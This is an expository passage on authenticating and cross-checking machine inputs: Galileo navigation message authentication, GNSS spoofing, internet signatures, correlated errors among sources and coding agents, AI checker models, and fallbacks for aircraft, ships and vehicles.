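3. The receiver checks that the key is one of Galileo's.
4. The receiver uses the key to compute the tag again from the stored data. If the result matches the tag it stored, it accepts the data as authentic.

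The third step relies on a chain of keys that Galileo prepares in advance. It starts from a random key and repeatedly applies a one-way function F, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

K(i − 1) = F(K(i))

Galileo then releases the keys in the opposite order. When key 7 arrives, the receiver applies F to it and should get key 6, which it has already checked. Someone who has collected every key up to 7 still can't work out key 8. The chain leads back to a root key that carries a full digital signature. The receiver checks this signature with Galileo's public key, and certificates link the public key to a root authority of the European space programme.

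Only some satellites send authentication data at any moment, but their tags also cover the other satellites' data. A forger who guessed a 40-bit tag would be right about once in a trillion attempts.

### Why the receiver needs a clock

Once a key is public, anyone can make a valid tag for false data. A tag is evidence that data is genuine only if it reached the receiver before the key was published, and the receiver needs a clock to check this. *Practical Spoofing Attacks on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication* (2025) explains that the cryptographic check establishes only that the data, tag and key belong together.

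The receiver's clock can be fairly rough. Under the guidelines, it must be within 15 seconds of Galileo's time. If the error is larger but no more than 165 seconds, the receiver may use a slower kind of tag, whose key comes five minutes later. Beyond 165 seconds, it must not use the service. A quartz clock that is wrong by ten parts in a million drifts by 0.86 seconds a day, so it would exceed the 15-second limit after about 17 days without correction.

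Most receivers correct their clocks from the satellites, which is circular when they need the clock to authenticate the satellites' signals. According to the guidelines, a time computed from authenticated data is not itself authenticated. *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers* (2024) expects self-driving cars to check their clocks continuously against a time server, and aircraft to rely on stable clocks that engineers reset during maintenance. It adds that an adversary can delay messages to and from the time server, so the outside source needs protection too.

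### The message is authentic, but the distance may be false

A valid tag proves that the navigation data came from Galileo and that nobody altered it. It does not cover the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its distance to the satellite. If someone picks up a genuine signal and retransmits it, the tag is still valid because the message is unchanged, but the delay makes the measured distance too long. The clock rule can't detect this because it allows 15 seconds, in which light travels 4.5 million kilometres.

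The European Union states in its guidelines that a position computed this way "cannot be considered authenticated", and recommends adding other tests, such as those of signal strength and direction. Its *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) restricts the service to uses that cannot endanger life, unless certified systems complement it. The document also says there are no plans to certify receivers, so an owner has to trust the manufacturer to have implemented the checks correctly.

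An authentication check can also fail when there is no spoofing. Finnish researchers recorded real jamming in eastern Estonia that was too weak to make their receiver lose the satellites. According to the abstract in RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026), some checks failed even though there were no false signals. A receiver that treated every failure as spoofing would raise many false alarms near a conflict zone, where jamming is common.

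### Galileo and GPS in late 2026

Galileo's OSNMA service was declared operational on 24 July 2025. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has had to carry an OSNMA-capable tachograph, which records driving hours. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) also mentions timing receivers, Romanian patrol vessels and a chip for wearable devices.

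Nobody seems to have published a count of the receivers that check the tags. Europeans register very roughly 350,000 new trucks and buses a year, so the tachograph rule alone should soon account for hundreds of thousands of these receivers. But 350,000 is only about one in 11,000 of Galileo's more than four billion users. The tachograph is also unusual because it mainly protects regulators against drivers and haulage firms with a reason to falsify their own records.

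Galileo's next step is to authenticate the distance that a receiver measures to each satellite. Its Signal Authentication Service encrypts part of the signal used for this measurement, so a forger cannot generate that part in advance. On 16 September 2026, five satellites transmitted it for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands used it to find their positions. EUSPA's *Galileo achieves first-ever civil authenticated GNSS position using Signal Authentication Service (SAS)* (2026) calls this the first civil position for which both data and distance were authenticated. The Norwegian test was at Jammertest, during deliberate spoofing. Validation will follow in 2027, before the service becomes operational.

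In ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026), the agency's head of Galileo engineering says users "will know they can trust the position their device is showing". This claim is stronger than the service definition, which states that none of Galileo's civil services guarantees a position by itself. The service definition seems right, since an attacker could still retransmit the whole encrypted signal with a delay. But the new service should make it much harder to fake ranges that place a receiver at a position the attacker chooses.

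GPS has no civil authentication yet. Slides from the US Department of Transportation (DOT) show that a 2021 policy told it to develop requirements and a funding strategy. Hansen and Skalski (2026), in *DOT Liaisons to the GPS Enterprise*, describe two parallel plans without giving dates for either:

- One would build authentication of data and range into the newer civil signals, which requires work on both the satellites and the ground control system.
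- The other would authenticate only the navigation data, through a separate channel, with help from the Coast Guard.

The second plan looks easier because it would not change the satellites. It would also include the data on the original civil signal, which matters because that signal was still the only fully operational one in April 2026, according to the U.S. Space Force (2026).

A technique called Chimera is the main candidate for authenticating the range. The satellite makes small changes to its ranging code at places that depend on a secret key, then reveals the key. The receiver, which has recorded the signal, checks whether the changes are where they should be. *Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Fast Channel Chimera Marker Key Package* (Cole and Shah, 2026) describes how the key could arrive over the internet within seconds, or from the satellite itself within minutes. Chimera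 is one of the experiments on NTS-3, an American test satellite that went into orbit in August 2025, but it remains a proposal for GPS.

Europe may authenticate GPS data before the United States does. EUSPA's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* says that Galileo's messages will in future authenticate the data on the original GPS signal.

### Signatures on the inputs of software agents

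The internet has had signatures for much longer, and agents already benefit from some of them. The table gives rounded figures for 2025 and 2026.

| What carries the proof | What a valid check shows | What it leaves open | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names (DNSSEC) | The numerical address came from the name's owner | Whether traffic to that address arrives there | About a third of users have resolvers that check; about 5% of .com names are signed |
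| Route origins (RPKI) | The network named as the origin may announce those addresses | Whether the route really leads to that network | More than half of all routes |
| Web connections (HTTPS) | The server controls the domain name | Whether the page is true | 95–99% of pages opened in Chrome |
| Files (Content Credentials) | Who signed the file, and that it is unchanged | Whether it shows what it appears to show | No reliable count; rare for text |
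| Tool listings | The publisher controls a certain account or domain | Whether the tool does what its description claims | No reliable count |

A signature protects a domain name lookup only if the name's owner signs and the resolver checks, so the two figures have to be read together. If signing and checking were independent, fewer than 2% of .com lookups would be protected. The real share depends on which names people look up.

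Signed route records have spread further, and most of the largest networks now discard announcements that contradict them. But the records cover only a route's origin. In the 2022 thefts from users of Celer Bridge, the hijacker's announcement listed Amazon, the rightful owner of the addresses, as the origin, so it passed the check.

Nearly all connections are encrypted, but anyone who registers a domain name can get a free certificate within minutes. The day-old fake news site that Le Chat cited could have had one as valid as any newspaper's. Since September 2025, industry rules have required all certificate issuers to confirm control of a domain from several places on the internet, which makes a local route hijack less useful to an attacker.

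An encrypted connection also protects a page only in transit. If an agent copies a figure from the page into its notes, or another site repeats it, the copy carries no proof of origin. A signature attached to the content itself, like Galileo's tags, can travel with it. Content Credentials do this for photographs and video, and some cameras and image generators add them automatically. The signature on a photograph of a screen can show that the photograph is genuine, but not that the image on the screen was.

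The official Model Context Protocol registry, which lists tools, opened in preview in September 2025. Publishers must prove they control an account or domain name before listing a tool under it. This stops a stranger from publishing under a known company's name, but it doesn't verify what the tool does.

### An authentic statement can still be false

All these methods identify who issued a statement, but none of them checks whether the statement is true. According to Galileo's service definition, for example, OSNMA authenticates a satellite's data even when Galileo has marked that satellite's signal as unhealthy. This is sensible, since a receiver needs an authentic warning as much as an authentic orbit, but it would be a mistake to design a receiver that treats "authentic" as "safe to use".

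The misleading DAI price that Compound's lending contracts used in 2020 was authentic in the same sense. Coinbase signed the prices it published for such contracts, and its signature on the $1.30 price was valid.

Anything sent from a hijacked account passes every test of origin, as the false Associated Press tweet did. In September 2025, attackers tricked the maintainer of several JavaScript packages into giving up access to the account, then published malicious versions under the maintainer's name. The packages together had more than two billion downloads a week. Projects that fetched the new versions got them from the right registry, over an encrypted connection, and from the usual publisher's account.

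Sometimes the legitimate owner of an account publishes the harmful code. That same month, researchers found that a tool for sending email from AI agents had begun to copy every message to the tool's author, after 15 harmless versions. A signature on each version would have shown that they all came from the same person, but not that the tool had become harmful.

Signing also creates a new common dependency. If someone stole Galileo's private keys, every receiver that relied on them would accept the thief's messages. Galileo has prepared for this with an alert message that tells receivers to stop using OSNMA and fetch new keys from the service centre. This can only work for receivers that can get the alert and reach the internet.

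### Higher costs for attackers, and a trail for investigators

The best argument for signatures is that they leave fewer places to guard, which is useful even if they don't establish that an input is true. An attacker can falsify an unsigned input anywhere between the source and the agent, but needs the issuer's key, account or cooperation to falsify a signed one. The issuer is usually better able to guard these than its readers are. Attackers will move to whatever remains open, as the theft of the JavaScript maintainer's account suggests, but phishing one careful maintainer is still harder than altering traffic that nobody checks.

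Signatures also help to show where a falsehood entered. Because Coinbase's price was signed, investigators could rule out tampering between the exchange and Compound and look for the cause at the exchange. Spoofing investigators have had no comparable evidence and have relied on the shape of tracks and the timing of wars. OSNMA would help them less than Coinbase's signature helped, since a failed check suggests at most that Galileo did not send the message and gives no clue to who did. An agent's inputs can be traced this way only if its software stores the signature with the fact.

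Both benefits shrink when a machine also accepts unsigned inputs, because a forger can imitate those. Resolvers accept unsigned names, networks accept routes that have no record, and a receiver that checks Galileo's tags may still use unsigned GPS signals. Refusing all unsigned inputs would close that gap but leave a ship with only some of its satellites and a research agent with almost nothing to read. An operator can reasonably demand signatures from a price feed or a tool registry, where the issuers are few and known. On the open web, a search may return pages from ten strangers, and knowing which of them wrote each page helps only a little.

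## Cross-checking sources whose errors may be linked

An agent that can't tell whether a page is true can still compare it with others. This works well against errors that arise separately in each source. It works much less well if one cause can produce errors in several sources at once, and counting the sources doesn't show whether such a cause exists.

### Votes, medians and averages

If a question has only a few possible answers, such as whether a payment has arrived, a machine can take the answer that most of its sources give. Prices and positions seldom match exactly, so for these it can instead take the median, the middle value after sorting. Suppose five feeds show prices of 48, 59.8, 60.0, 60.1 and 60.3, and the 48 is false. The median is 60.0. It stays at 60.0 if the feed at 59.8 also goes wrong and shows 48, but a third false feed could bring it down to 48. The median of n sources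 stays within the range of the true readings as long as fewer than half of the sources are false.

Using the median price from five exchanges would probably have protected Compound's borrowers in 2020, because the price of DAI jumped on only two.

An ordinary average gives much weaker protection. With the one false feed above, the average is 57.6, and whoever controls that feed could push it below 50 by showing 5 instead of 48. Averaging reduces random noise, and giving accurate sources more weight reduces it further. If the errors are independent, the best weight for each source is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the typical size of its error. A source with a typical error of one metre then gets nine times the weight of one with a typical error of three metres. But this means the source with the best past record does the most harm if it starts giving false readings.

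These rules assume that one machine reads every source itself. Agreement is harder when several machines must settle on one value by exchanging messages, because a faulty machine can send different values to the others. Suppose A, B and C must all act on C's reading, and C sends "sell" to A and "hold" to B. When A and B compare messages, A has one "sell" and one "hold", and cannot tell whether C sent conflicting messages or B misreported what it received. With a fourth machine, D, A, B and D each collect the same three reports of what C sent, and all reach the same majority. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that tolerating f faulty machines takes at least 3f + 1 machines, so one fault requires four and two require seven. Digital signatures can relax this requirement if messages arrive within a known time, because they let B prove what C sent.

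### Five sources and one common origin

Suppose five sources each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time, and an agent follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.9% of the time.

Now suppose that half of each source's errors come from a common cause that misleads all five in the same way. That happens 5% of the time, and the majority is then certain to be wrong. In the other 95% of cases, each source is independently wrong about 5.3% of the time, and three or more are wrong together about 0.13% of the time. Overall, the majority is wrong about 5.1% of the time, six times the rate in the first calculation.

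| How often the answer is wrong | Independent errors | Half the errors from a common origin |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Majority of five | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| Majority of a very large number | Almost never | 5.0% |

After the first three sources, adding more of the same kind hardly helps.

The common origin also makes a unanimous answer less reliable. If errors were independent, a unanimous answer from all five would be wrong about once in 59,000 times. With the common origin, it is wrong 6.5% of the time, while the majority in a split vote is wrong only 0.6% of the time. A split vote is more reliable because it shows that the common origin did not mislead all five. This result assumes that an error in the common origin always misleads all five, but something similar happens in a satellite receiver, where a complete set of false signals leaves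 no residual.

A simple formula expresses how much linked sources are worth. If n equally reliable sources have errors with correlation ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent sources. Five sources with ρ = 0.5 are worth about 1.7, and even a thousand would be worth just under two. The formula describes averages, so it is only a rough guide for votes. In the example above the correlation is about 0.47, which also makes the five sources worth about 1.7.

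### Separately written programs

The correlation is seldom known in advance. Software engineers met this problem early, when they hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and combining the versions' outputs by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, for a simplified missile defence system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million random inputs, and the researchers compared its output with that of a trusted reference program.

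Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs had failed independently. Programs from different universities failed together, so a common teacher does not explain the shared failures. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the programs' limited precision.

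Supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The original conclusion was moderate, that voting may still help, but by less than a calculation that assumes independence would predict.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

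Most of these shared failures come from one geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the first circle has a radius of 13 and the second has a radius of 5. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and this part seems to have been hard rather than ambiguous.

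They then let every possible group of three programs vote, 17,296 groups in all. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents, but the benefit was uneven. Voting removed mistakes peculiar to one program, which cut the worst case from 10,469 failures to 419. It did not remove the mistake that many programs shared, and nearly a third of the groups still failed at least once. The published totals fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, so any group that contains two of the 18 fails on them too.

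In Knight and Leveson's counts, one student's program failed about 702 times on average, and a group of three under the same voting rule would have failed 37 times. Voting cut failures by a factor of about 19 among the students' programs but only 3 among the agents'. The agents' programs failed less often, but their failures were more alike. This comparison uses one specification and depends largely on one mistake, so the ratio could be very different for another task.

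Changing the supplier helped only slightly. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 34 of 52 from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of 158 from different systems. None of the admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so any one of them would have done at least as well as a vote, although nobody could have known this beforehand.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used more varied tasks. They collected programs for 224 problems from 12 models, most of them small or old. Letting five programs vote raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent errors would have allowed. When all five came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Rewording the request made almost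 no difference. The programs' failures were also more alike on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values, than on ordinary ones, even though a cross-check is most needed in unusual cases.

Testing cannot fully settle whether rare errors are independent. If two sources are each wrong once in 10,000 cases and their errors are independent, both should be wrong together once in 100 million cases, and confirming that would take several hundred million cases. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that for this reason experiments cannot justify assuming independence where software must be extremely reliable.

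### Checking a website from several places

Certificate issuers have a cross-check designed to catch one kind of shared error. Before issuing a certificate for a domain name, an issuer asks the applicant to prove control of it, for instance by placing a certain code on the website. The issuer then connects to the site and looks for the code. If a hijacker has redirected the issuer's traffic, the hijacker's server can supply the code instead. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) cites attacks in which hijackers obtained certificates this way. Through that ballot, issuers and browser makers adopted a rule that issuers check from several places, because many hijacks affect only part of the internet.

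The CA/Browser Forum has tightened the rule in stages. Its *Latest Baseline Requirements* have required an issuer to use at least four remote locations in addition to its main one since 15 June 2026, and require five from 15 December. The main location's check must succeed, and at most one of four or five remote locations may fail to confirm it. The locations must be at least 500 kilometres apart, and those that confirm the result must be in at least two of the world's five internet registry regions. The locations may not share stored answers from the domain name system, because one false answer could then mislead them all.

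Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues, in *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?*, estimated the protection by simulating hijacks against about a million domains that used the certificate issuer Let's Encrypt. For the median domain, attacks from 76% of networks failed to obtain a false certificate when the issuer checked from one location, and attacks from 88% failed when it checked from the several locations it then used. The cross-check therefore halved the share of networks from which an attack would work. Adding two locations at other cloud companies would have raised the 88% to over 97%, and also requiring every location to agree would have raised it to over 99%. Today's rule requires more locations than Let's Encrypt had then, so current protection is probably better than 88%.

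These figures exclude hijacks that spread across almost the whole internet, because every location would then see the same false site. Issuers and network operators defend against those in other ways, including signed route records and public monitoring, which is very unlikely to miss a worldwide hijack.

Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues report in *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let's Encrypt* that the checks added almost no delay because they run at the same time. About 1% of legitimate requests failed, usually because the domain's settings were wrong or had not yet spread through the domain name system, and trying again normally worked.

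Specialists can disagree about what makes locations independent. Bonjean (2026), in *Clarification on multiple RIR requirement for MPIC*, asked the forum's members whether the rule on registry regions referred to where a location is or to which registry had issued its internet addresses. One member remembered the rule as being about the addresses. Others, including Henry Birge-Lee, replied that it was about physical location, which largely determines the routes that traffic takes. Birge-Lee added that locations inside a single cloud company can be diverse enough if they are far apart. That is true for route hijacks but not for a fault in the cloud company's own software, so independence has to be judged separately for each kind of error.

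### Clocks that consult many servers

Computers usually set their clocks by querying time servers over the internet. Since a reply takes time to arrive, each reply gives the client a range of possible clock errors, not an exact figure. Suppose four servers give ranges of −3 to 7, −2 to 10, −5 to 3 and 895 to 905 milliseconds. The first three overlap between −2 and 3, so the client keeps them and discards the fourth. It then averages the remaining readings, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. A client with two servers can detect a disagreement but can't tell which server is wrong. With four, it can still outvote one false server if another is unreachable.

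In Chronos, a more cautious design, the client queries a random sample of perhaps 15 servers from a pool of hundreds. It discards the lowest third and the highest third of the readings and averages the rest. An attacker would need at least ten of the 15 servers to control that average completely. If the attacker controlled a quarter of the pool, about one sample in 1,250 would include that many. The client also compares the result with its own clock and draws a new sample if something looks wrong.

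This calculation assumes that the false servers are a minority of the pool. But a client normally finds its servers through the domain name system, and false answers there could fill the whole pool with an attacker's servers. Many time servers also take their own time from GPS, so if GPS time is wrong, all 15 servers in a sample could give the same wrong time. Servers with the same owner can also fail together. In November 2012, two public time servers of the US Naval Observatory jumped back to the year 2000 for almost an hour, and the clocks on some company networks that relied on them jumped back too.

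### Vehicles with several kinds of sensor

Inertial sensors and cameras, unlike a second satellite receiver, do not rely on satellite signals, so their errors usually have different causes from those of the first receiver. Many vehicles therefore combine the satellite position with readings from inertial sensors and with camera images that software matches to a stored map.

The usual method predicts the vehicle's position from its motion, then corrects the prediction with each new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. If the prediction has a typical error of 10 metres and the satellite position has one of 3 metres, the estimate moves 92% of the way to the satellite position. This weighting is the best choice when the satellite error is random, but a bad one when the signal is false. Researchers have misled such combinations of sensors in published work.

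A vehicle can reduce this danger by comparing its sources before it combines them. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information*, developed software that does this on ordinary phones. It fits a smooth path through positions from Wi-Fi and mobile networks, requires the path to match the measured speed and acceleration, and raises an alarm if the satellite position is too far from that path. In tests that included real false signals at Norway's Jammertest exercise, it caught up to three times as many attacks as simpler methods at a low false alarm rate. Liu and Papadimitratos assume that the attacker falsifies only the satellite signals, which seems reasonable for a short attack. But phones help build the databases behind Wi-Fi positioning by reporting the networks they detect along with their own satellite positions, so months of spoofing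 in one area could put false positions into the database.

Taking a majority vote among sensors can also give the wrong answer. A car with a GPS receiver, a Galileo receiver and a camera has three estimates of its position, but a spoofer may falsify both satellite positions, which would then outvote the camera. The car's designer should group sources that can fail together and give each group one vote. The satellite receivers and the camera would then disagree, which would show that something was wrong but not which group to believe. Wheel sensors, which measure distance travelled, could break the tie.

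### Ten pages, one origin

The same rule applies to an agent that reads the web. Suppose ten pages report a company's sales, and seven give a figure that the other three, including the company's own filing, contradict. If the seven all copied one news report, and the two pages besides the filing copied a regulator's database, the seven pages have one origin and the three have two. If all ten pages had copied each other closely enough for their errors to have a correlation of 0.9, they would count as about 1.1 independent pages.

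An agent can trace a claim's origins by following each page's links and citations back to a page that cites no source, or to a record made by someone who could have known the fact directly. Dates help because a page cannot have copied a later one, although publishers can change the dates they display. If a page names no source, its wording may still show that it was copied.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared facts. Two reporters who independently read the same filing should both get the sales figure right, but they are unlikely to misspell the same name or swap the same two digits. The matching false tracks in the Red Sea pointed to a common source for the same reason. Checking for shared mistakes is becoming less useful on the web because AI models can easily rewrite one report in ten styles, though numbers and rare details survive rewriting better than phrases do.

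Some copying leaves no visible trace, and an attacker can invent an impressive original source as well as the pages that cite it. An agent that cannot establish where several pages got a claim should therefore count them as one source. This will sometimes undervalue honest pages that reached the same conclusion independently. The loss is small for most questions, but it could leave an agent with too little evidence about a subject that few people have covered.

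### A second model as a checker

Many developers have a second AI model check the first one's work. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula that shows when this helps less than expected. In each situation, let b be the probability that the first model makes an error and t the probability that the checker misses it. The share of all cases in which an error gets through is

average(b) · average(t) + covariance(b, t)

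where the covariance is positive if the same situations are difficult for both models. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with b = 2% and t = 10%, and half are hard, with b = 18% and t = 90%. The averages are 10% and 50%, so independence would let errors through in 5% of tasks. The true figure is 8.2%, because most errors occur where the checker is weakest.

Buying the checker from another company removes only some of the shared weaknesses. Ghanem points out that models from different companies may have learned from much the same public text and may use the same search tools. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* is mainly an argument and does not measure how often models miss each other's errors when they write, defend and test software. But the coding experiments and the correlation between trading models from different companies both support its general point.

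An operator can measure how closely two models' errors are linked by mixing known errors from other sources with the first model's own and having the second model check them all. If the checker misses the first model's errors more often than equally difficult errors from elsewhere, the two models share blind spots.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list conformity, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently, among the main ways that groups of agents fail. A checking model or human reviewer should therefore answer the question before seeing the first model's answer.

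Giving the checker different evidence is probably more useful than using a different brand of model. A checker that reads the original filing or queries another exchange avoids the problem in Zhu and colleagues' test, where both agents searched the same contaminated results. For numbers, an ordinary program is often the better checker because it does not interpret text the way a language model does, but it catches only the errors that someone thought to test for.

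### Cost and delay

An agent can query many sources at once, so five quick queries may take little longer than one. The delay depends mostly on how many replies the agent waits for. If each of five sources answers in time for 99% of queries, all five do so for only about 95%, while at least three do so for 99.999%. Requiring every source to agree protects best against a false value, but it also lets one slow or false source block every action.

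Tracing origins takes longer than querying, because each step depends on the one before. For sources that an agent uses every day, the operator can trace the origins once in advance and again whenever the supplier changes something. For example, the operator can ask the supplier of a price feed which exchanges the prices come from. On the open web, the agent has to trace a claim when it needs to use the claim. The extra effort is worthwhile before a large payment that could go to the wrong account, but not for choosing a restaurant.

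If the budget allows only one more source, it should provide a different kind of evidence. In the example with five linked sources, adding hundreds more of the same kind would still leave the majority wrong about 5% of the time. Suppose the agent instead acts only when the majority agrees with one outside source that is also wrong 10% of the time, but for unrelated reasons. Both would be wrong together in only about 0.5% of cases. However, the two would disagree about 14% of the time, and the majority would be right in most of those cases.

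## What a machine does once it doubts an input

When two sources disagree, a machine usually has to do something before anyone knows which one is right. It can switch to another source, continue from its last accepted reading, slow down, stop or ask a person. Engineers call this response a fallback. A correct alarm does little good if the machine has no safe fallback.

| Fallback | Example | Cost | How it can cause harm |
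|---|---|---|---|
| Switch source | An airliner navigates by ground beacons | Upkeep of the beacons and of the skill to use them | The second source may share the fault or be out of range |
| Continue on memory | A ship estimates its position from its last fix, speed and heading | The error grows with time | *Royal Majesty* ran aground this way because nobody noticed the switch |
| Slow down | An exchange limits how far a price can move in a few minutes | Genuine changes take effect late | Aave's limit on rate increases helped produce a false value |
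| Stop | Qatar ordered every ship in its waters to halt in October 2025 | The work does not get done | Machines that stop together can block a road, a port or a market |
| Ask a person | A pilot asks a controller for headings | Delay and the person's time | Requests may arrive faster than people can answer them |

For a single machine, stopping is worthwhile if

q·H > D

where q is the probability that the input is false once the alarm has sounded, H the harm from acting on a false input, and D the cost of stopping. If half of all alarms are real and a stop costs $1,000, the machine should stop when the harm could exceed $2,000. If attacks are so rare that only 9% of alarms are real, the harm has to exceed about $11,000.

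Sometimes D is small. According to *Falske signaler truer norske systemer* (Wasenius, 2026), interference from Russian territory has prevented mapping work in Finnmark, in the far north of Norway, but surveyors can come back another day. An aircraft has fewer chances to stop. CANSO describes a region beside a conflict zone where interference led crews to divert six flights in 2024 and to abandon three take-offs with the aircraft already rolling, which is itself risky.

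D also rises when a whole fleet stops at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights in large parts of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm this first. A single taxi pausing for a minute would hardly have mattered, but the requests came in together and the staff fell behind. The waiting taxis added to the traffic jams, even though nobody had falsified anything.

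### Aircraft and ships without satellites

Airliners can work out their position from their distances to several ground beacons, and most aircraft that fly on instruments can also follow older direction beacons and landing beams. But the *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), from OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for flight crews and dispatchers, warns that beacons may be many hundreds of miles apart in the areas where spoofing happens. CANSO wants countries to keep a minimum network, but they disagree about what that means. Some plan for enough beacons to reach an airport and land, others for enough to continue normal service. During interference, the flight computer may also stop tuning the beacons automatically, so pilots have to tune them by hand.

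Inertial navigation needs no outside signal. The manufacturer Honeywell Aerospace gives a typical drift of 1–2 miles an hour for a self-contained unit, so after three hours the position is 3–6 miles out. That error is tolerable over an ocean but too large for finding a runway in cloud. Some newer aircraft have hybrid units that also use GPS data. If a hybrid unit detects spoofing in time, it can drop that data and continue on its own sensors. Otherwise the false GPS data can corrupt the inertial position as well.

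This may be part of what happened near Baghdad in September 2023, in the first series of spoofing events that airline crews reported. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing* (2024) counts about 20 reports and lists apparent failures of inertial units among the symptoms. Afterwards, some crews could not navigate without headings from controllers.

Controllers can guide only a limited number of aircraft at a time, and CANSO worries that they rarely practise the older procedures. An aircraft that reports low confidence in its position is also no longer allowed to fly at reduced distances from its neighbours, so controllers may have to move other aircraft away from their most efficient altitudes.

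Ships have more time. Haley and Goward, who want crews to practise navigating without GPS, say the largest position jumps off Long Beach in January 2026 lasted only a few minutes. A ship at 12 knots covers one nautical mile in five minutes, so a 10% error in its estimated speed would put its estimated position off by less than 200 metres. *Royal Majesty* sailed for more than a day on positions estimated this way.

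### eLoran in 2026

A ship that has to navigate for days without reliable satellite signals needs another source of position. The main candidate is eLoran, a modern version of a radio system that Allied ships and aircraft used in the Second World War. Ground stations send signals at about 100 kilohertz, and a receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least three stations. The signals are much stronger than a satellite's and have a wavelength of about three kilometres, so imitating them over a wide area would take a large installation. They are harder to jam or forge than satellite signals, though both are still possible, and they cover only a region.

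South Korea has three Loran transmitters. On 1 December 2026 its oceans ministry announced three more, according to RNTF's *GPS Backup* (2026), although press reports give no sites, schedule or budget. A South Korean politician counted 78 days of North Korean jamming in 2024 and 248 in 2025. Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026) reports that China, Russia and Saudi Arabia also kept their Loran systems running after much of the West had closed its own.

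Britain leads the western revival, but its national service does not exist yet. The government plans initial operation by 2028 and full operation by 2030, according to the trade publication GovConExec. France has said it will join the British effort. Canada has only a proposal from an employee of Nautel, a member of RNTF. RNTF's *eLoran proposal in Canada, research in Europe* (2026) reprints it.

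The UK government's *Landmark government investment to safeguard the essential signals we all rely on* sets aside £71 million to begin work on eLoran and estimates that losing satellite navigation for 24 hours would cost the economy £1.4 billion. On those figures, eLoran would pay for itself by preventing 5% of the losses from one such day. This overstates eLoran's likely benefit, because a complete outage is much rarer than regional interference and the system helps only people who have bought a receiver.

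A backup also needs its own source of time. According to the strategy text in RNTF's *New UK Space Strategy has lots on Resilient PNT* (2026), Britain intends to have a new National Timing Centre send time to the eLoran transmitters by 2030, so that the transmitters depend less on GPS.

### Thirty student pilots in a simulator

A crew has to work out what is wrong before using any fallback. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025), Durieux, Taylor and colleagues had 30 student pilots fly a simulated Cessna 172 through three scenarios. In the first, false distances and headings led towards the wrong airport. In the second, the pilots made an approach in poor visibility with a false heading towards the parallel runway and a displayed speed that was too high. In the third, the displayed speed fell to zero after take-off. No alarm sounded, and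 no controller took part.

The students took 46.7 seconds on average to respond, and all of them seem to have suspected a failed instrument first. Some then responded to the wrong problem, for example by diving steeply to regain speed that the aircraft had not lost. The researchers classed these dives as dangerous. More experienced students had fewer bad outcomes and were more likely to use the radio when unsure.

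Beginners took 52 seconds on average to respond, intermediate students 47 and advanced students 42. The paper reports this difference as highly significant, but the test looks like a mistake. Treating the level numbers 1, 2 and 3 as one set of measurements and the three average times as another gives exactly the reported statistic, 221.90. Such a test shows only that the times, 42 to 52, are larger than the level numbers, 1 to 3. Experience may well shorten the response, but with seven beginners and nine advanced students, the ten-second gap could also be due to chance.

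The speed scenarios are also flawed because aircraft measure airspeed from air pressure, so spoofing would not normally change the reading. A student who blamed the airspeed indicator was making a reasonable diagnosis. The study is better evidence of how inexperienced pilots handle a false instrument reading than of how airline crews handle spoofing.

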